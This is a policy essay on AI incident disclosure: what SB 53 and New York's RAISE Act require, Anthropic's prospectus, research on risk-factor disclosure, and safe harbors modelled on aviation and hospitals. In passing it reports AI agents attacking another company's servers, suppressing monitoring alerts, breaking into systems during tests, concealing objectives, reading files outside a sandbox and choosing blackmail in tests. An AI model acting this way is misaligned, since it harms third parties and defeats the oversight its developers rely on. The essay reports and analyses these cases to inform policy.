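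The argument about catastrophic risk is the most debatable. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company's servers could well be evidence that something much worse is possible, and officials might read the definition that way. But OpenAI would have had to make that judgment about itself before officials knew anything. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that companies must settle such difficult questions before they have to report, even though reports are meant to gather the facts needed to settle them.

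OpenAI later disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. This seems to fit the definition better because it involves a model defeating its developer's monitoring, but officials would still need to find deception and a higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured in Anthropic's July break-ins, and the models mostly described what they were doing, so Anthropic could have made an even stronger case for staying silent.

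A required report might also have contained very little. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a report under the RAISE Act must state the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, and must include "a short and plain statement" describing it. A company could meet those requirements in a paragraph. OpenAI's voluntary announcement had more detail than that, but Arnold and Llerena still listed more than a dozen questions it left open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen warning signs.

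SB 53 and the European code are also vague about the internal use of models. Both require developers to report on it, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what to disclose about these models. They also acknowledge that a developer could attract public or official scrutiny by revealing that its models work with little human oversight. A developer can therefore comply most safely by giving a vague summary.

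Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report, before any harm occurs, anything likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected behavior and security failures. They would keep the basic report short so that a lower threshold would add little burden, and let agencies investigate further. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't reduce what it has to report by looking less carefully.

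### What companies have written to comply

Developers whose voluntary reports were poor had the most room to improve under the new laws. The Future of Life Institute noted that Meta and xAI were among the companies that published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. For companies that already disclosed a great deal, SB 53 made detailed promises riskier than vague ones, because it lets the state fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes.

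In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic introduced a "frontier compliance framework" to meet the law's requirements. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments first published in 2023, as a separate document.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, later called Anthropic the first company to create a weaker framework of this kind and said it had no binding provisions on internal use of models, according to Mowshowitz's summary. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use. If Calvin is right, Anthropic met that requirement with a description that commits it to little.

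Amodei defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He also said that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. These positions are compatible, because a company can want stricter rules for everyone and still have its lawyers avoid promises that only it could be fined for breaking. Anthropic did more than the legal minimum by keeping a voluntary policy and continuing to publish very long system cards. But the compliance framework is weaker than the voluntary policy, and it is the only one of the two that California can enforce as Anthropic's framework.

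OpenAI's experience shows why lawyers might advise this. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model whose hacking ability OpenAI had rated "high". The Midas Project said that OpenAI's published framework required models at that level to have safeguards against their own misbehavior, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

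OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that also had the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project rejected OpenAI's reading of the framework, partly because OpenAI had conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests.

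Critics could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both a specific rule and the rating that appeared to trigger it. A company with a vaguer framework, or one that rated its model's abilities less frankly, would have given them nothing to compare. OpenAI's candor therefore carried a penalty. But SB 53 was supposed to make it possible to hold companies to their own words, and that was much of its purpose. A state could keep this benefit and reduce the penalty by setting some of the rules itself, so that a developer could not lower its risk just by promising less.

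Some of the most damaging disclosures since SB 53 took effect have been more specific than the law requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, and it disclosed that these had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, which need not include a count of unprotected conversations. The disclosure got little attention at first. According to The Next Web, most coverage of the report led with Anthropic's higher rating for the risk of misalignment.

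### What Anthropic told investors

A much older American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks to their business in a prospectus. Investors who lose money can sue over important errors or omissions without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26, is the draft of its prospectus. It covers some of the same behavior as Anthropic's system cards and incident reports, so readers can compare how the company describes a finding under each set of rules.

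The section on risks takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO document, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section's length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

The table compares statements from the prospectus that journalists reported with what Anthropic had already published.

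| Subject | Prospectus | Earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | AI models in general, including Anthropic's, have shown behavior resembling blackmail | Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs of one version of a test that left it few alternatives |
| Break-ins during tests | Four models got into real systems, with no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight | The models acted recklessly, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulation based on one incident |
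| Safeguards | They are incomplete, people have got around them, and they may fail to work as intended | Filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations |

The prospectus does contain specific disclosures. Mills describes its account of one break-in, in which a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic also gave investors a warning that few companies would want to give. According to Nolan, it said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

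But the wording tends to make Anthropic's problems sound like everyone's. The statement about blackmail covers AI models in general and mentions Anthropic's own in passing. In one sense this is fairer than the headlines of May 2025, since rivals' models had done the same thing in tests. It is also less useful, because a reader can't tell how often any model did it or under what conditions.

Anthropic's statement about the break-ins is more reassuring than its September report. The two are consistent, because a model can pursue an assigned task recklessly without having goals of its own. But Anthropic had already withdrawn its first explanation of the break-ins because it relied too much on what Claude said it believed, so the absence of evidence about the models' goals is only weakly reassuring. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier versions of one model had in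 rare cases actively obscured misaligned behavior.

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic discussed existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passive sentence that begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". This wording leaves open whether Anthropic's leaders share those concerns. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

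Fear of lawsuits could explain this style. Before the filing, The State of AI, an opinion site, wrote that if Anthropic used the terms its own staff use, it would give plaintiffs and hostile politicians a formal admission that its product might be catastrophically dangerous. The site added that critics could quote Anthropic's own head of alignment science against it if it played the danger down. The prospectus reads like a compromise between these two approaches.

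But the audience also matters. A prospectus tells investors about threats to the business, and they may care more about $750 billion in computing commitments than about how often Opus 4 blackmailed someone in a test. Anthropic had already published the details elsewhere, so it had little reason to repeat them all. The comparison shows that a company's compulsory disclosure can be less informative than its voluntary disclosure about the same events, but it can't show what a company that publishes no frank system cards would put in its prospectus.

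Courts have somewhat limited the use of hypothetical warnings. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders might misuse people's data, because Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. Companies therefore have good reason to admit when a risk has materialized. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which is less evasive than saying only that they "may" be.

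### Do risk factors inform investors?

Since 2005, most American public companies have also had to list risk factors in their annual reports. Studies of thousands of filings have since found these disclosures more informative than critics expected. The critics had predicted boilerplate, meaning generic text that satisfies the rule and tells readers little.

*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that they wrote most about the kinds of risk they faced. Pure boilerplate would have looked much the same whatever risks a company faced. Investors also appeared to use the information, because it was reflected in share prices.

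Much of the text was still of little use to investors. Bao and Datta (2014), in *Simultaneously Discovering and Quantifying Risk Types from Textual Risk Disclosures*, used software to sort the risks into 30 types and compared them with the later volatility of the companies' shares. About two-thirds of the types had no significant effect on how risky investors thought a company was. Some of the others seemed to reassure investors, perhaps because a company that described a problem clearly appeared to have it under control. This resembles the benefit of stealing thunder, which means disclosing bad news about oneself before others do.

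In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how often companies' risk disclosures mentioned particular people, places, organizations, dates and amounts. The market reacted more strongly to filings with more of these details, and analysts were better able to judge the companies' risks. This suggests that a law requiring developers to report the number of test runs and the share in which a model misbehaved should inform readers more than one requiring a summary of the developer's conclusions.

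In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied the change from voluntary to compulsory risk-factor disclosure. Before 2005, companies could include risk factors to protect themselves from certain lawsuits. Those most likely to be sued listed more risks, updated them more often and described them in more readable language. Once disclosure became compulsory, the other companies' disclosures improved and the gap narrowed. The best disclosers did not simply drop to the minimum, but their risk factors became a less useful sign of how risky they were.

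AI developers might follow the same pattern. A law would probably improve the reports of companies such as xAI more than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer would then no longer stand out just for including a section on risk, which would reduce both the penalty and the reward for candor.

Even professional investors can miss bad news in a long document. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared companies' filings from one year to the next. Most of the wording usually stayed the same, and when a company changed it substantially, its shares tended to do worse over the following months. Changes to the risk factors predicted this especially well. The share price barely moved when the filing came out, which suggests that investors had not compared it with the previous one. Readers of a 200-page system card are unlikely to do better. SB 53 requires a developer that changes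 its framework significantly to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Lawmakers could also require each model report to list the tests added, dropped or changed since the last one.

Because share prices can measure only what companies disclosed, none of these studies shows how much bad news companies kept out of their filings. Investors also have stronger reasons than most customers to read disclosures carefully.

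### Small companies, free speech and the legal minimum

Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues against broad disclosure requirements. In *AI Model Facts*, he points out that a large company can spread the cost across a big legal staff, whereas a startup may not have a general counsel. When mistakes carry penalties, a small company has to spend money on checking every statement instead of on its product. He expects such rules to make the AI market more concentrated.

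This objection is strong against rules that cover every developer but weak against SB 53. Few startups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and those that do are exempt from most of the duties until their revenue passes $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by computing power and later switched to revenue, as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The drawback of the exemption is that a small company could build a dangerous model and owe the public very little information about it.

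Perault's constitutional argument is more serious. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most willing to allow disclosure requirements when the information is commercial, "purely factual and uncontroversial," and not too burdensome to provide. Perault cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California. One concerned a law requiring online companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and the other a law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated content. In both, the court objected that the state was making companies express opinions.

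A developer's prediction of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is also partly an opinion, while the number of times a model chose blackmail in 100 runs is a fact, though a controversial one. A law that requires standard measurements may therefore be easier to defend in court than one that requires a developer's views on risk. The research on specific wording suggests that readers would also learn more from the measurements.

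Perault proposes a short fact sheet with items such as the model's release date, supported languages, training data cutoff and scores on well-established tests. A small developer could produce one easily, but it would contain nothing likely to embarrass anyone. He would leave further disclosure to competition, hoping that companies would try to outdo each other. This is close to Anthropic's "race to the top", which companies with the most to hide have little reason to join.

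Under any disclosure law, companies may come to disclose only what the law requires. A manager who used to ask whether readers would want to know something can now ask whether the law requires it instead. In 2026, several developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Competition is enough to explain this, but California's new power to fine companies for breaking their published frameworks also encouraged it.

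So far, system cards do not support the fear that disclosure laws produce boilerplate. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept publishing long cards with unflattering findings since California's SB 53 took effect, although the law requires much less. But a year is a short time, and both companies had this habit before the law existed. A developer that starts out under the law might never publish more than it requires.

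Congress could turn the minimum into a maximum more directly, by barring states from requiring more than a federal standard does. Anthropic shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz, who reviewed a leaked copy, thought it was stronger than a competing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced it would be better than no bill. Amodei acknowledged that the company could have handled the matter better. If a federal law froze the current definition of a critical safety incident, states could not close the gap that Arnold and Llerena found after the attack on Hugging Face.

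## Can legal protection for reporting remove the penalty?

Disclosure laws mostly work by punishing companies that stay silent. Lawmakers can also protect those who report, and other industries offer four ways to do so. A regulator can promise immunity to those who promptly report their own mistakes. An official body can accept reports in confidence, so that customers and journalists don't learn who made them. Courts can exclude evidence of repairs and internal reviews, so that a company doesn't help its opponents in court by investigating and fixing a failure. And the law can protect employees who report what their employer wants to hide. This last protection doesn't reduce the penalty a company faces for disclosing a problem, but it makes hiding one riskier.

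In an earlier example, a developer stood to lose $10 million by disclosing a finding and $50 million if someone else exposed it, so disclosure paid only if the chance of exposure was above 20%. If $6 million of the $10 million came from fines and lawsuits and the rest from customers leaving, a law that removed the fines and lawsuits would lower that threshold to 8%. If protection for employees also raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 10%, the developer would do better to publish the finding than to hide it, though it would still lose the $4 million from customers leaving.

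### How pilots report their own mistakes

In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary program through which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report hazards, including their own errors. The FAA asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognized that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

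The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works. Each report has a strip with the sender's name. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt, and normally keeps no copy. Its staff remove other details that could identify anyone, alert the FAA to urgent hazards, and publish what they learn. The FAA promises not to ask for the original reports or use them to punish anyone.

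The FAA may still hear about a pilot's mistake from someone else, such as a controller. It can then rule that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions are met:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
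- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she learned of it or should have.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

The ban on using reports removes a penalty for candor, because a pilot who reports a mistake is no worse off than one who says nothing. The waiver goes further and rewards reporting by forgiving part of the penalty for the conduct itself.

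People evidently trust the system. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. The monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000, according to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*. The growth doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented, and some of it probably comes from more air traffic and easier online filing.

The system would be harder to run for AI developers. One pilot among hundreds of thousands can stay anonymous, but there are only a few frontier developers. A report that hundreds of agents had attacked a platform for sharing AI models would identify OpenAI even if its name were removed. The five-year condition would also suit developers badly, because a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could lose its protection after one violation, when regulators would most want to hear about the next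 one.

### What happened when hospitals admitted errors

Until 2001, the University of Michigan's health system typically handed malpractice claims to defense lawyers. It then began investigating each claim. If it found a medical error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. If it found no error, it explained why and fought the claim if necessary. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims and costs before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007.

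| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The program may not explain the whole drop in malpractice claims, because claims fell throughout Michigan in the later years of the study. The health system also had its own insurance company and usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national record of malpractice payments. A doctor who had to admit a mistake therefore bore little of the penalty.

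A later study had a better comparison. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programs with hospitals that had not. New claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not get worse at any of them. Together, the two studies are good evidence that hospitals can admit errors without paying more, and weaker evidence that doing so saves them money.

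Legal protection alone has done less. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. McMichael, Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied eight years of claims against doctors in one specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For the others, claims were 46% more likely to become lawsuits in states with apology laws, and payouts more than doubled (Claims Journal, 2019).

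The researchers' explanation is that patients can often see a surgical error themselves, but may not know that a doctor missed a symptom until the doctor apologizes. The patient can't quote the apology in court but now knows there may be a reason to sue. The evidence is mixed, however. A study by Ho and Liu, described in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, found that malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws. According to *Evidence Shows Apology Laws Are Largely Ineffective*, most of these laws are weak because they protect expressions of regret but not admissions of error.

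If the researchers are right, a similar law for AI would help developers most with failures users have already noticed, such as GPT-4o's flattery, and least with findings only the developer could reveal, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. People can learn from such a finding, once it is published, that they have a case, even if a judge never lets a jury see it.

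### Keeping repairs and reviews out of court

American courts already give companies some protection when they fix a problem. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that a company was negligent or that its product was defective. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair because it could look like an admission of fault.

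The rule would probably cover the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised to add in May 2025, at least for people harmed before then. But many courts do not extend it to a company's investigation of what went wrong, and plaintiffs quoted OpenAI's explanations. California courts also do not apply the state's version of the rule to strict liability claims, which do not require proof of negligence. The Raines' lawsuit includes such claims.

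Hospitals have stronger protection for internal reviews. Most states keep doctors' reviews of their colleagues' work out of malpractice trials, and a 2005 federal law protects safety analyses that hospitals prepare for approved outside organizations. Patients can still get their medical records. A similar rule for AI might let plaintiffs see a model's logs but not the developer's analysis of them. Those plaintiffs would lose more than patients do, because any doctor can read a medical record, whereas outsiders may struggle to tell from logs why a model misbehaved.

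Such a rule would also do little for system cards. It would encourage staff to write frank internal reviews, but a developer would probably lose the protection for any review it published, so it would have another reason to keep its reviews private.

Having no legal protection may be worse, however. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that after an incident, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer to bring in lawyers rather than safety engineers. Findings are then "buried to avoid creating evidence of negligence", which the paper says has happened in cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues want governments to change liability and the rules on what companies must hand over in lawsuits, to give companies less reason to bury findings. They also doubt that any voluntary system will get developers to share near misses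 that could hurt their reputations, and they recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Trout works for a company that insures AI and needs this information to set prices, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

### Proposals for AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts who discussed what would happen if a developer disclosed a risk before anyone could reduce it. Participants suggested a safe harbor, because without one, developers and others may have "strong reasons to suppress information". They also favored sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. The paper raises these as open questions, so it doesn't specify which penalties to waive or on what conditions.

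Some participants wanted an organization independent of government and industry to help companies share information, and cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model. But NASA, a government agency, runs ASRS. The lesson from aviation is that the body receiving the reports should be separate from the one that punishes people.

The safe harbor proposed by Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors and outside researchers, not developers that disclose their own findings. Without it, an auditor might turn down work on the riskiest systems for fear that a developer would sue if its share price fell after a critical report. Researchers also worry that a developer will suspend their accounts. The proposal would protect both groups if they acted in good faith, followed agreed rules for testing and disclosed problems responsibly. It would not give them blanket immunity, and Brundage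 and colleagues warn against leaving a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. Developers could adopt much of this by contract without a new law.

This safe harbor would not reduce a developer's penalty for candor. But it would make concealment riskier, because outsiders would be freer to look for faults and publish them.

### What California and New York already protect

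| Protection | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps incident reports out of public records requests | Yes | Yes |
| Waives penalties for prompt reporting | No | No |
| Stops the attorney general from using reports | No | No |
| Adds protection for AI developers' employees | Yes, for some | No |

Both laws offer confidentiality without immunity. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the office that receives incident reports must consider passing them to the attorney general. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA agreed not to see pilots' reports. Exempting a report from public records requests also doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. From 2028, the New York office will publish anonymized information about incidents every year, but readers may be able to guess which developer was involved.

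The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also protects some honest mistakes. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception could help a developer that publishes an early explanation of an incident and later has to correct it, as Anthropic did in 2026, but it would not excuse the incident itself.

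SB 53's strongest protection is for employees. It bars developers from punishing covered employees, or using a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

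Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed SB 53's secure channel for raising concerns but found its protections inadequate. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and don't cover going to the press. Someone who learned that managers had cut an embarrassing sycophancy result from a system card would probably get no help from SB 53, because the result would not point to a catastrophe. Stronger protection would make leaks more likely, which could discourage testing unless the law also required certain tests.

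### Negligence, secrecy and headlines

Immunity could excuse carelessness. A company might run dangerous tests without proper safeguards and report each accident to avoid a fine. The FAA limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations and accidents, and an AI law could also exclude companies that ignored earlier warnings. California accuses OpenAI of ignoring warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, so a law with that exclusion might not have protected the company. Lawmakers could also waive only government fines and let victims seek compensation. Michigan's hospitals did not ask patients to give up compensation in return for honesty.

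A more limited rule would stop officials from using a developer's report against the developer but let them act on evidence from other sources. That would remove the penalty for candor without excusing the conduct. But when only the developer has evidence, as with Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, this rule amounts to immunity.

Confidential reporting could also leave the public uninformed. Aviation partly avoids this because anyone can search the reports in NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, although NASA does not verify them. But someone choosing between two AI models needs to know which developer reported a fault, and a system like NASA's would remove that detail. If developers could satisfy regulators with a confidential report, they might stop publishing findings they now disclose voluntarily.

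No law can protect a developer from bad publicity. The backlash over Claude's blackmail came from customers and commentators, so immunity from fines would have made no difference. A safe harbor would have mattered more in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI faced lawsuits and official inquiries, though a state law could not have stopped the European Commission from asking questions.

### Which findings to keep confidential

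Confidential reporting works best when other developers and officials can act on a finding but customers can't, or when publishing the details would help attackers. But customers need to know about faults that affect them, and people outside the company need to know when a model has harmed someone.

| Finding | Who should hear first | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A near miss in testing, such as Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox | A confidential reporting body that can warn other developers | A summary without the developer's name |
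| A weakness in monitoring that the developer has not yet fixed | Officials and other developers with the same weakness | A full account after the repair |
| A break-in at another organization | The victim and officials | A prompt account naming the developer, with the causes to follow |
| A fault that users may encounter, such as sycophancy or invented approvals | Users | The developer's name, how often it happens and how to avoid it |
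| A worrying result from an alignment test, such as blackmail | Readers of the system card | The result and test conditions, if possible beside rivals' results |

The blackmail test is the hardest case. It resembles a near miss because it harmed nobody, but if Anthropic had told only officials, Google's customers might never have learned that Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail as often as Claude.
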